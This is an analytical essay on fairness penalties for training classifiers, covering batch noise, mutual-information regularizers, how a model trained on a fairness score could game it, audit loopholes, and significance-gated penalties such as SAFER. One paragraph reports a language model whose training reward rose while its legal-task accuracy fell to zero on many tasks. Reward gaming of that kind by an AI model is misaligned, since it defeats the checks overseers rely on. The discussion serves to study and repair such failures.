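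Small batches also distort the disparity, because noise makes the absolute gap between groups too large on average. Averaging probabilities is less noisy than counting decisions, since probabilities vary less from person to person than zeros and ones do. If predictions within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over four people has a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for yes-or-no decisions at a 50% approval rate. But in a batch with 60 people from one group and 4 from the other, two groups with identical true soft rates would still show an average disparity of about 0.08.

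Averaging the gradients over many batches therefore does not give the right gradient for the whole dataset. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that the empirical unfairness penalty it studies is biased and notes that batch training needs unbiased gradients to guarantee convergence. For one penalty, a squared distance between the groups' distributions of predictions, the paper constructs an unbiased estimate from random batches. This estimate is closely related to a classical one that needs at least two people from each group. The Duong–Conrad utility, which passes the gap through an absolute value and two square roots, has no equally simple correction.

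Experiments suggest that the bias matters in practice. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) introduced FERMI, a penalty that provably converges with small batches, and compared it with three other penalties on the Adult data at batch sizes from 1 to 64. With one person per batch, none of the other three beat a naive baseline. With four, FERMI did almost as well as it did with the full dataset. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) tested a later version on Adult data in which the minority group was under-represented. At batch sizes of 2 and 8, four of the five rival methods did worse than they had with the full data. Both papers tested their own methods, but the results fit the theory.

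Batches of 64 are still common, and some methods depend heavily on them. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to diagnose disease from eye scans and chest X-rays. At every step, the method compares all the age, sex and race groups in a batch of 64. Among patients who have the disease, it selects the group with the lowest average predicted probability of disease, which is most at risk of missed diagnoses. Among healthy patients, it selects the group with the highest average, which is most at risk of false alarms. It then adds a penalty when the scores of the patients in these groups overlap with those of patients with the opposite diagnosis.

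Choosing the worst group in each batch tends to pick small groups more often, because their averages fluctuate most. Suppose five groups have the same true average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between patients. Four groups have 30 patients each in the comparison and one has three. The smallest group would then have the lowest average about 37% of the time, compared with 20% if all five were equally likely to be lowest. In the X-ray data, patients aged 50 to 65 make up 27% of the images, and about 20% of all images show an enlarged heart. If the condition is equally common at all ages, a batch of 64 would include only three or four images of enlarged hearts from that age group.

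The size of the penalty also depends on the batch. To keep the penalty smooth, Kurian and colleagues replace the highest and lowest raw scores with a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and this sum grows with the number of patients. If a batch has 50 healthy patients with a raw score of −2 each and four sick patients from the worst group with a score of +2 each, the model separates them perfectly, but the formula gives a penalty of 1.3. With one sick patient instead of four, the penalty is zero. It is also zero when a batch lacks the patients needed for a comparison, because the method then skips that term.

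Even so, the method reduced disparity with little loss in performance. Kurian and colleagues measured equalized odds disparity from the ratios between the lowest and highest error rates across groups, with zero meaning equality. Averaged over age, race and sex, and over six training runs, it fell from 0.354 to 0.226 on 3,300 eye scans and from about 0.25 to 0.127 on 82,282 X-rays. The AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, fell by only 0.006 and 0.007, respectively. None of the five rival methods achieved a lower average disparity on either dataset. Noise that varies from batch to batch can partly average out over thousands of training steps. Every race group in the eye data was also large, with 1,100 scans from black patients, for example, so the results don't show how the method would handle the much harder case of a group of ten.

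### A trained penalty based on mutual information

The closest thing to a trained version of an uncertainty-aware fairness penalty comes from Incremona, Pozzi and colleagues (2026), in *A differentiable and uncertainty-aware mutual information regularizer for bias mitigation*. Their measure of unfairness is mutual information, which is how much one can learn about a person's group from the decision. For a protected attribute z and a decision ŷ, it is

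I(z, ŷ) = Σ p(z, ŷ) · log[ p(z, ŷ) / (p(z) p(ŷ)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of group and decision. It is zero when all groups have the same approval rate, which is statistical parity, and it works for any number of groups.

For two groups, mutual information is roughly w_A · w_B · δ² / (2p(1 − p)), where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of the population and p is the overall approval rate. It is 0.0067 for both lenders in the running example, and would be 0.0201 if the groups were the same size and had the same approval rates as before. Mutual information therefore gives less weight to a disparity that affects a small share of people, but it doesn't account for whether the disparity was measured on 110 people or 11,000.

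Incremona and colleagues obtain a slope by treating each decision as a random draw that comes out positive with the model's predicted probability, a method they call a Bernoulli relaxation. They can calculate the expected result exactly, so they do not simulate the draws, and p(ŷ = 1 | z) becomes the group's soft rate.

The relaxed mutual information can exceed the true value, although they state that it never can. Suppose everyone in one group has a predicted probability of 60%, everyone in another group of equal size has 90%, and both are above the cut-off. Everyone is approved, so the true mutual information is zero, but the relaxed value is 0.063. Their proof uses the data-processing inequality, by which adding noise to a decision cannot increase the information it contains about the group. The inequality doesn't apply here because the relaxed decision is drawn at random using the original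 probability, which may contain information about the group that the yes-or-no decision has discarded.

They also state that the relaxed value falls short of the true one by at most the largest binary entropy of any prediction. Binary entropy measures doubt. It is zero when the model is certain and peaks at log 2, or 0.69, when the prediction is 50%. A single applicant at 50% would raise the limit to 0.69, which is also the highest possible mutual information with a yes-or-no decision, so the bound is informative only if the model is nearly certain about everyone.

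The relaxation did much better than the bound in Incremona and colleagues' own data. They sorted test cases into six bins by how uncertain the predictions were. The relaxed value was within about 2% of the true value for confident predictions and 20 to 25% too low for the least certain ones.

Three further features deal with noise:

- **Fixed counts.** They estimate how common each combination of inputs and protected attributes is once, from the full training set, and keep those figures fixed. Batches of 256 supply only the predictions. This prevents a batch with few group members from distorting the group shares. The soft rates still depend on who is in the batch, however, and mutual information is a convex function of those rates, so the batch penalty is still too high on average.
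- **Kernel smoothing.** Their artificial dataset has ten input attributes with about 960 billion possible combinations and only 50,000 records, so almost every combination is unique. They let each record borrow counts from its eight nearest neighbours, with less weight for records that differ in more attributes. A soft rate does not strictly need this, since one can average predictions over a group without knowing how often each combination occurs. Still, they found slightly lower accuracy and higher mutual information with very little smoothing.
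- **Dropout averaging.** They switch off a random 20% of the network's parameters, calculate the penalty, repeat this ten times and average the results. Each pass amounts to a slightly different model. Because of the convexity, the average penalty is at least as high as the penalty on the averaged predictions.

The dropout step makes the penalty "uncertainty-aware" in their sense. The penalty accounts for uncertainty about the fitted model, but only by averaging the ten results, since it has no term for how much they differ. It does not account for uncertainty about the disparity itself. That would require a separate evidence gate, which shrinks the penalty when the statistical evidence of a disparity is weak.

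Incremona and colleagues tested the method on the artificial dataset, in which the protected attributes affect the outcome only through correlated inputs, and on the 2001 Dutch census. The census task was to predict whether each of 60,420 people had a high-level or low-level occupation, with sex and age as the protected attributes. Training minimised (1 − α) times the log loss plus α times the penalty, so α = 0.7 corresponds to a penalty weight of λ = 2.3, and α = 0.2 corresponds to λ = 0.25.

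They compared it with four other methods. Reweighting gives training records different weights, and massaging alters some of their labels. Reject option classification changes decisions close to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the protected attributes and penalises the first when the predictions are correct. The table shows test results for a standard neural network, using settings of α that Incremona and colleagues highlight and nearby settings for adversarial debiasing.

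| Method | Artificial data: mutual information | Accuracy | Dutch census: mutual information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 0.0229 | 79.2% | 0.0126 | 79.6% |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.0113 | 78.7% | 0.0097 | 77.6% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.0122 | 78.5% | 0.0104 | 78.1% |
| Reweighting | 0.0127 | 77.1% | 0.0097 | 76.1% |
| Massaging | 0.0135 | 77.4% | 0.0099 | 76.3% |
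| Reject option | 0.0115 | 76.9% | 0.0096 | 75.9% |

On the artificial data, the penalty did better than every other method on both measures. On the census data, it was clearly more accurate than the three methods that change data or decisions, at about the same level of unfairness. Adversarial debiasing was more accurate than the penalty but slightly more unfair. Mutual information grows with roughly the square of the disparity, so the disparity falls by a smaller percentage than mutual information does. Halving mutual information cuts the disparity by only about 29%, and the 23% reduction on the census data corresponds to about 12%.

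In the published results on the artificial data, the network's accuracy and mutual information oddly each stay the same to four decimal places at every α from 0.2 to 0.6, although a smooth penalty would normally have a gradually increasing effect. The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, a plain penalty on the difference in soft rates. Raising the number of dropout passes from one to ten did reduce unfairness with little change in accuracy, so the averaging seems to help, but the results don't show how much better the full method is than the plain penalty.

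In the experiments, having a usable slope made training much faster. Incremona and colleagues also optimised the true, unrelaxed mutual information using a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of 200 candidate models, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this for 150 generations. With 50,000 records, the genetic algorithm took 14 hours and 49 minutes, while gradient descent on the relaxed penalty took 47 minutes.

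## What would a model learn to do if it were trained on this score?

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The Duong–Conrad utility might rank lending models sensibly once they are trained, but training a model on it by gradient descent would reinforce any change that raises the score, including changes that have little to do with fairness.

The damage depends on how the measure differs from the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results showing that optimising the measure still helps if very large errors are rare compared with very large values of the goal. If such errors are common enough, further optimisation makes the true outcome worse.

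The incentives described below are deductions from the formula, not observations.

### Rejecting everyone

A lender that rejects everyone in two groups of 50 applicants scores 0.994, the highest score in Duong and Conrad's synthetic data. A lender that approves 25 people from each group scores only 0.92. The disparity is zero in both cases, but s is 0.006 for the first lender and 0.085 for the second, because the posterior variance of an approval rate is smallest when the rate is near 0 or 1.

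An ordinary disparity penalty is also zero for a lender that rejects everyone, but it is equally zero for one that approves half of each group, so the choice between them depends on the prediction loss. By contrast, the utility itself pushes approval rates away from 50%, up if they are above it and down if they are below it.

With a moderate penalty weight, the prediction loss keeps this pull small. Suppose 70% of applicants in both groups repay and the inputs contain no useful information, so the best prediction for everyone is 70%. At λ = 1, adding the utility to the loss raises the best prediction to 71.3%. With 1,000 people in each group, the shift is less than 0.1 percentage points. The shift is also smaller when the inputs are informative, because confident predictions respond less to the penalty.

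If exactly half of the applicants repay, the penalty exerts no pull on a prediction of 50%, and an uninformative model keeps predicting 50% until λ passes about 14. Log loss rises sharply if the model moves everyone's prediction close to 0% or 100%. For example, giving everyone a 2% chance of repaying would raise the log loss from 0.69 to 1.97 and reduce the penalty by only about 0.03λ.

A large enough λ can overcome any such resistance. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) gives the general condition for a related penalty, whose fairness term dominates once its weighted gradient is much larger than the gradient of the rest of the loss. In the paper's experiments, increasing the weight narrowed the gap but worsened predictions, as expected.

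What the model learns also depends on the fairness criterion. Equal opportunity covers only applicants who would repay. A reasonably good model approves more than half of them, so the score pushes it towards approving all of them, as does the prediction loss. The remaining danger is that the model also approves applicants who would default, since they don't count towards this criterion and only the prediction loss discourages approving them.

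### Hiding behind a small sample

When the disparity is above 0.5, more uncertainty raises the utility, so a very unfair model could improve its score by making its unfairness harder to measure.

This is harmless under statistical parity. The group sizes are fixed, so s can rise only if a group's approval rate moves towards 50%. When the disparity is above 0.5, one group's rate is above 50% and the other's is below, so moving either rate towards 50% also narrows the gap.

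Predictive parity is different because it compares the shares of approved applicants who repay. In Duong and Conrad's definition, n is then the number of people the lender approved, so the model controls its own sample size. Here is an extreme case:

| | Group A: repaid / approved | Group B: repaid / approved | δ | s | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95 of 100 | 1 of 20 | 0.90 | 0.04 | −0.79 |
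| After | 95 of 100 | 0 of 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.57 |

The lender now approves almost no one in group B and its disparity has grown, yet its score has improved. Soft counts make this slightly worse, because Duong and Conrad's scaling assumes that each group has at least one person. A model could reduce its soft number of approvals in a group to less than one, and the group's normalised variance would then exceed 1, up to a limit of 1.5.

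Accuracy gives strong protection here. If the lender's predictions are right on average within each group and its cut-off is 50%, everyone it approves has at least a 50% chance of repaying. At least half of the approved applicants in each group should then repay, so the true disparity can't be above 0.5. The exceptions are groups with very few approvals, badly calibrated models, and uses with a much lower cut-off, such as screening for a rare disease. Soft counts also weaken the protection because they include rejected applicants.

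At ordinary disparities, the incentive is reversed. Suppose two lenders each approve 100 applicants from group A, 90 of whom repay. The first lender approves 10 applicants from group B, of whom 7 repay, and has a utility of 0.56. The second approves 50, of whom 35 repay, and has a utility of 0.60. The repayment rates are the same, but the second lender scores higher because it approved more people from group B.

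### Choosing the wrong people on purpose

Predictive parity has another weakness, which doesn't depend on the uncertainty term. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) proves that for many fairness criteria, the best-performing model may have to cherry-pick, which means selecting someone over a better candidate from the same group. Most discussions instead treat cherry-picking as a trick that a malicious designer might use.

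Their example is a university that admits women by a stricter standard than men, so a larger share of the women it admits succeed. Suppose it admits 100 men, of whom 70 graduate, and 20 women, of whom 18 graduate (these numbers are invented). If the next-best female applicants each have a 60% chance of graduating, the university could lower its bar for women and admit 40 more, which would bring the women's graduation rate down to 70%. Or it could admit six women who are certain to drop out, which would bring the rate down to 69% with far less teaching.

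The utility rises from 0.59 to 0.95 with the first solution and to 0.91 with the second. The uncertainty term favours the first solution, which is the better one, because it is based on more people, but the difference is small. Log loss also penalises cherry-picking, since the model has to predict success for people who are bound to fail.

The problem does not arise for every criterion. As Favier and Calders explain, earlier work showed that under statistical parity or equal opportunity, with a standard measure of performance, the best fair model uses a separate cut-off for each group, so it never needs to prefer a worse candidate to a better one from the same group.

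### A weaker push where most models are

Most real classifiers have disparities well below 0.5. In that range, uncertainty lowers the score but also weakens the pressure to reduce the disparity, and weakens it more as the disparity shrinks. The table shows the penalty's slopes for the small lender (110 applicants), with s held at its current value of 0.189.

| Disparity | Slope in δ | Slope in s |
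|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.85λ | 0.23λ |
| 0.10 | 0.72λ | 0.34λ |
| 0.05 | 0.62λ | 0.39λ |
| close to 0 | 0.49λ | 0.41λ |

An ordinary penalty has a slope of λ in δ, however small δ is. For the large lender, the slope stays close to λ until the gap is less than about one percentage point.

Training stops narrowing the gap when the next small reduction would raise the prediction loss by as much as it lowers the penalty. Suppose that reducing the gap from 0.20 by an amount x raises the prediction loss by 4x². At λ = 1, an ordinary penalty would bring both lenders' gaps down to 0.075. The Duong–Conrad penalty would do the same for the large lender but leave the small one with a gap of about 0.11. If closing the gap reduces accuracy only slightly, the difference between the two penalties' results is smaller, and if it doesn't reduce accuracy at all, both penalties close the gap completely.

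Even with no gap between the two groups' approval rates, the small lender would have a penalty of about 0.09λ, which only more data or more extreme approval rates could reduce. Training can't collect data, so it could reduce this penalty only by moving both rates together towards 0 or 1. With both rates at 58% and λ = 1, the prediction loss would limit this shift to about 0.9 percentage points.

This last effect is the most likely to matter in practice, because it arises with a small group and a moderate gap, which are both common. Constant decisions require a very large λ, and hiding in a small sample requires a very large disparity.

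### The recruiter who rejects a small group

Duong and Conrad warn that someone who knew how the score worked could manipulate their method by making a disparity more uncertain so as to look less discriminatory. Their example is a recruiter who generally rejects candidates from a very marginalised group with few applicants.

With two groups and statistical parity, this would backfire. Rejecting the whole group gives that group the lowest variance possible for its size and also widens the disparity if the other group has a higher hiring rate.

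The trick can work when there are more than two groups and the score covers only the two with the largest disparity, as in Duong and Conrad's COMPAS test. Suppose a recruiter hires all 100 applicants from group A, 10 of 100 from group B, and the only applicant from group C. The largest disparity is between A and B, and the utility is −0.80. If the recruiter rejects the applicant from group C instead, the largest disparity is 1, between A and C, but it is so uncertain that the utility rises to −0.62. The score also no longer reflects how group B is treated. This works only if the disparity between A and B is above about 0.81, so only the most blatant discriminators benefit.

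Duong and Conrad's remedy is to merge minority groups into one large group. But in his dissertation, which reprints their paper, Duong writes that merging further marginalises groups that are already underrepresented and ignores the discrimination they face. He is criticising earlier methods for making training data fairer, many of which work only with two groups, but the objection applies equally to his and Conrad's remedy.

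The COMPAS results show how merging groups can hide a disparity. Merging the six Asian and four Native American defendants creates a group of ten. The support vector machine's favourable rate for this group is 60%, and the disparity of 1 between the two original groups disappears.

FairDo, Duong's own method for editing training data, keeps all the groups separate. This avoids hiding small groups inside larger ones, but four people are still too few to show how a model treats Native American defendants in general. A reasonable compromise is to merge groups when calculating the training penalty, if their members face similar treatment, and to publish each group's counts separately alongside the result.

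### Gaming that has already happened

The clearest example of training against a fairness score comes from federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. One method, FairFed, gives more influence to participants whose disparity is close to the overall disparity. *Fairis* (2026) describes an attack on FairFed in which the attacker adds a penalty to its own training that moves its disparity towards the overall figure instead of towards zero. The attacker gains influence while remaining unfair, even though it reports its disparity truthfully. The attack is limited by how unfair the honest participants already are.

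People can also make a model look fairer without changing it, by changing how they measure it. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to p-hacking, where researchers try many statistical analyses and report only the ones that gave the result they wanted. It distinguishes between switching to a more flattering metric and misusing a single metric. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) showed that different ways of evaluating the same model can produce very different values of a fairness metric. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) found in tests on face recognition that common metrics led to contradictory conclusions about whether a model was biased.

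New York City provides a large real-world case. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits, which compare selection rates by sex and race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 of these audits and found many ways in which they could miss discrimination:

- Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This often removed Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants from the results.
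- Auditors may pool data from several employers, so an audit can include little or no data from the employer that publishes it.
- If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Some audits used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores.
- In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown.

The missing data could change many results. A common rule of thumb treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each group's ratio could be if everyone with missing information belonged to that group. Under this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below four-fifths. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

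These findings show how much room employers have to report selectively, but not that they did so deliberately, since the law permits much of what Gerchick and colleagues criticise. Employers also had little to deter them. The New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

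### Repairing the training objective

One simple repair is to treat s as a constant when calculating the gradient, which most machine-learning software can do with a single command. The computer still updates s after every step, but the gradient no longer includes the parameters' effect on s. This removes the pull towards extreme approval rates and the direct reward for approving fewer people. It changes very little else for the small lender, since the slope with respect to group B's soft rate goes from −0.83λ to −0.85λ.

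However, s still affects how strongly the penalty pushes on the disparity. If the model starts approving fewer people from a small group for some other reason, s rises and the push can weaken. The procedure also no longer minimises a single fixed function, so an analyst can't compare two training runs by their final losses alone.

A more thorough repair fixes s before training starts. One can take the group sizes from the full dataset and set both approval rates to 50%, where the variance is largest. This gives

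s = 2.25 · (1/(n_A + 3) + 1/(n_B + 3))

which is 0.195 for the small lender, close to its original value of 0.189. With 50 people in each group, rejecting everyone and approving half of each group now both score 0.92. That removes the reward for extreme rates, but the prediction loss must still break the tie.

Fixing s suits statistical parity and equal opportunity, where the model can't change the group sizes. It works less well for predictive parity, where the group sizes depend on whom the model approves. The analyst could set s from the number of people approved by a model trained without a penalty, but if the new model approves only one person from a group, the fixed value will greatly understate the uncertainty. Also requiring a minimum number of approvals per group would help.

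Neither repair strengthens the weak incentive to reduce moderate gaps for small groups. The incentive is weak because of the utility's shape, and changing that shape means choosing a different penalty.

Auditing the trained model on held-out data can catch problems that the objective misses, but only if the audit uses a different measure. A lender that rejected everyone would again score highly if the audit recalculated the same utility on new people. A better audit would count approvals and errors separately for each group and check whether the people approved in each group are more likely to repay than those rejected.

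A separate measure can miss the same errors as the score used in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal tasks with a reward based on surface features of its answers. Early in training, the reward rose while accuracy on held-out questions fell, and by the end accuracy was lower on all 16 tasks and zero on nine of them. A separate score designed to diagnose this problem also failed. It varied widely between answers before training, but afterwards it was close to 0.99 for nearly all of them, although almost all were wrong.

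Loan decisions are very different from legal answers, but fairness measures can easily fail in the same way. An auditor who measured the plain disparity instead of the utility would still find nothing wrong with a lender that rejects everyone. The audit has to include a measure that gets worse when every applicant receives the same decision, such as the share of creditworthy applicants in each group who get a loan. The analyst should also choose this measure before seeing the results, because Simson and colleagues' findings suggest that some other measure will usually make the results look better.

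## Should unfairness be penalised less when the evidence for it is weak?

The Duong–Conrad penalty pushes the small lender towards equality about 15% less strongly than the large one. A strict evidence gate, which shrinks the penalty when the evidence is weak, removes nearly all of the push on the small lender and leaves the push on the large one almost unchanged.

### The case for a discount

An ordinary fairness penalty applies equally to real gaps between groups and to gaps that arise by chance, so training gives up some accuracy to reduce the chance gaps as well.

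Training can also create a real disparity this way. Suppose a model would approve 58% of both groups in the long run, but in the training data it happens to approve 58 of 100 people from group A and 4 of 10 from group B. A heavy penalty on this 18-point gap would train it to approve about two more of those ten. If the change carries over fully to future applicants, the model will approve about 76% of group B, 18 points more than group A.

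The problem grows with the number of groups. The Adult census data record five races and two sexes. If an analyst also uses four age bands and splits people by whether they are from the US, there are 269 groups to check, from broad ones such as women to narrow ones such as black women over 65 from abroad. Even if none of them faced a real disparity, testing each at the 5% level could flag about a dozen.

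### Two ways to test a disparity

A gate needs a measure of evidence. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, proposed a confidence interval called Bernstein-bounded unfairness, which holds at any sample size. It treats each person as a very rough estimate of the disparity, so that the average over everyone is the measured disparity. Bernstein's inequality then limits how far such an average is likely to be from the truth:

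P(|measured − true| > t) ≤ 2 · exp(−n·t² / (2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)))

Here n is the number of people, σ² is the variance of the individual estimates, C is the largest loss one decision can impose (1 for a rejection), and γ is the smaller group's share of the population. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives a 95% interval.

The guarantee makes the interval very wide. For the small lender it is 0.20 ± 0.82, which rules out almost nothing, whereas the usual large-sample formula gives ± 0.32. In Ethayarajh's test on a dataset of sentence pairs, the 95% interval contained the true value every time, even with 100 examples.

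Ethayarajh used the formula to show that datasets for measuring bias in language software were too small. If a system is five percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, proving it biased would take 11,903 sentences, 3.8 times as many as in WinoBias, then the largest such dataset. That figure assumes the highest possible variance, which is possible only if the system gets every sentence wrong. With an error rate of 30%, the same formula gives about 3,600 sentences, and the large-sample formula gives about 1,300.

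*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* avoids very wide intervals by switching between two methods. It sorts people into four cells by whether they belong to the group and whether they were approved. If every cell has at least 30 people, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error and reports a violation if the result is beyond ±1.96. Otherwise it uses its Bayesian test, described earlier. The large lender's smallest cell has 400 people, so it gets the Wald test. The small lender's has four, so it gets the Bayesian test, which gives a range of roughly −0.1 to 0.45.

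The paper compared this procedure with a fixed threshold of 0.1 on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small group of COMPAS defendants, the fixed threshold showed a violation in about half of the splits, depending on who was in the test set, while the size-adaptive test gave the same result every time. For one large group in the Adult data, the gap was below 0.1, but the size-adaptive test still found a violation.

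An older remedy multiplies each group's gap by that group's share of the population. Like mutual information, the result does not depend on the amount of evidence, so both lenders would get the same discounted gap of 0.018.

### How SAFER puts the test into training

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer), the most direct implementation of an evidence gate so far. It compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, as follows:

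1. **Count the decisions softly.** Each predicted probability f becomes σ((f − 0.5)/0.05), where σ is the logistic curve. A prediction of 60% counts as 0.88 of an approval and one of 45% as 0.27. This follows real decisions much more closely than averaging the probabilities. In the earlier example of two groups with equal soft rates of 60% but approval rates of 100% and 50%, the disparity on this measure is 0.37 instead of zero.
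2. **Measure the evidence.** The likelihood-ratio statistic Λ compares how well two explanations fit the counts: separate approval rates for the subgroup and the rest, or one shared rate. It is Λ = 2[n_S · D(q_S, q) + n_R · D(q_R, q)], where q_S, q_R and q are the approval rates of the subgroup, the rest and everyone, n_S and n_R are the group sizes, and D(a, b) = a·log(a/b) + (1 − a)·log((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Its square root is roughly the number of standard errors between the two rates.
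3. **Set the threshold.** Dividing the disparity δ by √Λ gives an effective standard error. The threshold b is 1.96 times that, so δ exceeds b exactly when √Λ exceeds 1.96.
4. **Penalise the excess.** The subgroup's penalty is 0.01 · log(1 + exp((δ − b)/0.01)), a smooth curve that is close to zero below the threshold and close to δ − b above it.

SAFER averages this penalty over all subgroups, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the log loss. If the soft counts match the actual decisions, the two lenders compare like this:

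| | √Λ | Threshold b | Penalty | Slope in δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lender | 1.21 | 0.32 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Large lender | 12.1 | 0.03 | 0.17λ | 1.00λ |

The gate opens smoothly over a narrow range. At the threshold, the slope is half its full value, and five percentage points below the threshold, it is under 1% of its full value. The small lender's disparity is 12 points below the threshold, so its gate is effectively shut. It would open only if the lender approved two or fewer of group B's ten applicants.

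SAFER also adds a small ungated term, 0.003 · √Λ. Without it, training would stop too early, because the gate starts to close on a penalised disparity as it shrinks towards the threshold. For the small lender, this term has a slope of about 0.02λ, a fiftieth of an ordinary penalty's slope.

SAFER avoids two problems that affect other uncertainty-aware penalties. It treats the threshold as a constant in the gradient, the same fix that works for the Duong–Conrad penalty, and it doesn't use the Wald statistic, which can become extremely large in tiny groups. If the small lender approved none of group B's ten applicants, the Wald formula would assign no uncertainty to group B's rate, and the statistic would rise to 12, whereas √Λ would be 4. In a test on the Adult data, a version of SAFER that used the Wald statistic placed 99% of its penalty on the 2.7% of subgroups with such extreme rates.

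The test inside the training loop is not valid evidence of unfairness, because the model has already adapted to the same data. SAFER therefore includes a separate audit on held-out people, which counts actual decisions and uses the size-adaptive intervals. For each subgroup, the audit reports a certified disparity, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. The certified disparity is 0.17 for the large lender, whose interval is 0.17 to 0.23, and zero for the small lender. The audit averages these figures over the subgroups. When it counts violations, it also applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which the training gate lacks, to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups.

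### How much the gate contributes

The paper tested SAFER on Adult, COMPAS, two credit datasets from Germany and Taiwan, and US census data on public health insurance, using equal opportunity as the main criterion. The number of subgroups ranged from about 32 to 285. In the held-out audits, an unpenalised model had certified violations in about 61 of 221 subgroups on Adult and 27 of 35 on COMPAS, but almost none on the German data.

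The mean subgroup size for Adult is about 300, not 19.9 as the paper states, though many subgroups are tiny. The paper's figure is the 4,522 training records divided by the number of subgroups, which ignores that each person belongs to 15 overlapping subgroups.

For the main comparison, the table shows each method's log loss on test data once it has halved the certified disparity. Lower log loss means better predictions. The squared-gap penalty is an ordinary penalty with no gate, and FAIRRET is a family of existing fairness penalties.

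| Dataset | SAFER | Squared-gap penalty | Better of two FAIRRET penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| German credit | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| US health insurance | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 |

SAFER did best on every dataset, though often by a small margin. Three older methods mostly failed to halve the certified disparity. The squared-gap penalty also just missed that target on COMPAS (0.0661 against a limit of 0.0646), although the paper counts it as successful.

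This comparison favours SAFER in two ways. First, it scores methods on certified disparity, which is approximately what SAFER trains on, so a method that narrows real gaps in small groups gets no credit for doing so. Second, the rival penalties average raw probabilities, while SAFER uses better soft counts, so we can't tell how much of its advantage comes from the gate and how much from the counts.

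The paper's ablations, which remove one part of SAFER at a time, suggest that the soft counts matter more than the gate. On Adult, replacing the soft counts with raw probabilities raised the log loss by about 0.14 at the same level of certified disparity. Removing the gate made no difference on COMPAS at any penalty weight, or on Adult at weights up to 1.

The gate helped most on the German data, where there was almost no certified disparity to remove. At λ = 20, SAFER's log loss was about 0.53, as good as with no penalty, while the version without a gate reached 0.69, the score of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. But the squared-gap penalty, which also has no gate, did almost as well as SAFER on the same data when its weight was well chosen. The gate's clearest benefit is therefore protection against a penalty weight that is too high.

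A simulation gives more direct support. It has one large reference group, 24 smaller groups with a true gap of 15 points and ten with no gap. At similar log loss, the average certified disparity in the largest of the disadvantaged groups was 2.3 points with SAFER, 4.7 without the gate and 4.3 with the squared-gap penalty. The paper calls this only suggestive because the standard deviations overlap. That seems too cautious, since with ten runs per method the difference between 2.3 and 4.7 is about four standard errors. The gate probably helps because it stops training from giving up accuracy to reduce gaps that are only noise, so more can be given up to reduce the well-established ones.

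### Four responses instead of two

A gate can only apply a penalty or withhold it. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a framework that sorts the results of an audit into four responses:

- **Mitigate** if the evidence is strong, precise and based on enough people.
- **Collect data** if the gap may be important but the evidence is insufficient.
- **Monitor** if there is a possible concern that doesn't yet justify targeted data collection.
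- **Take no action** if the evidence doesn't support any intervention.

Under the framework, an organisation looks at the size of the gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a level worth acting on, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant people in the smaller group. It then decides how much evidence to require, given the drawbacks of acting and of waiting. If the level worth acting on is ten percentage points, there is about a 74% chance that the small lender's true gap exceeds it, but with only ten people in group B, the natural response is to collect more data. The large lender should act to reduce its gap.

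Fan and Wang applied the framework to 38 audits of standard datasets. A rule based on the gap alone recommended mitigation in 32 of them. The framework, which also takes the evidence into account, kept that recommendation for eight of the 32, changed it to data collection for 20 and to monitoring for four. Nobody knows the right answer for these audits, so the result shows how much the framework changes decisions, but not whether it improves them.

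In simulations, where the truth is known, Fan and Wang report that the framework reduced false alarms from 37% to 4% and missed bias from 16% to 5%. These rates are hard to interpret because the published results give a missed-bias rate of 0.46% for a rule that always mitigates, and such a rule can't miss any bias. The average loss from decisions fell by only 19%, which suggests that much of the remaining loss comes from waiting.

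The framework did worst when real bias was very rare. With thresholds calibrated in other conditions, the losses from its decisions were 54.5% higher than those from the best possible rule, because it delayed action while evidence accumulated very slowly. It still did better than the rule based on the gap alone. For rare but serious harms, Fan and Wang suggest pooling data from outside sources or acting as a precaution.

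### The smallest groups get the least protection

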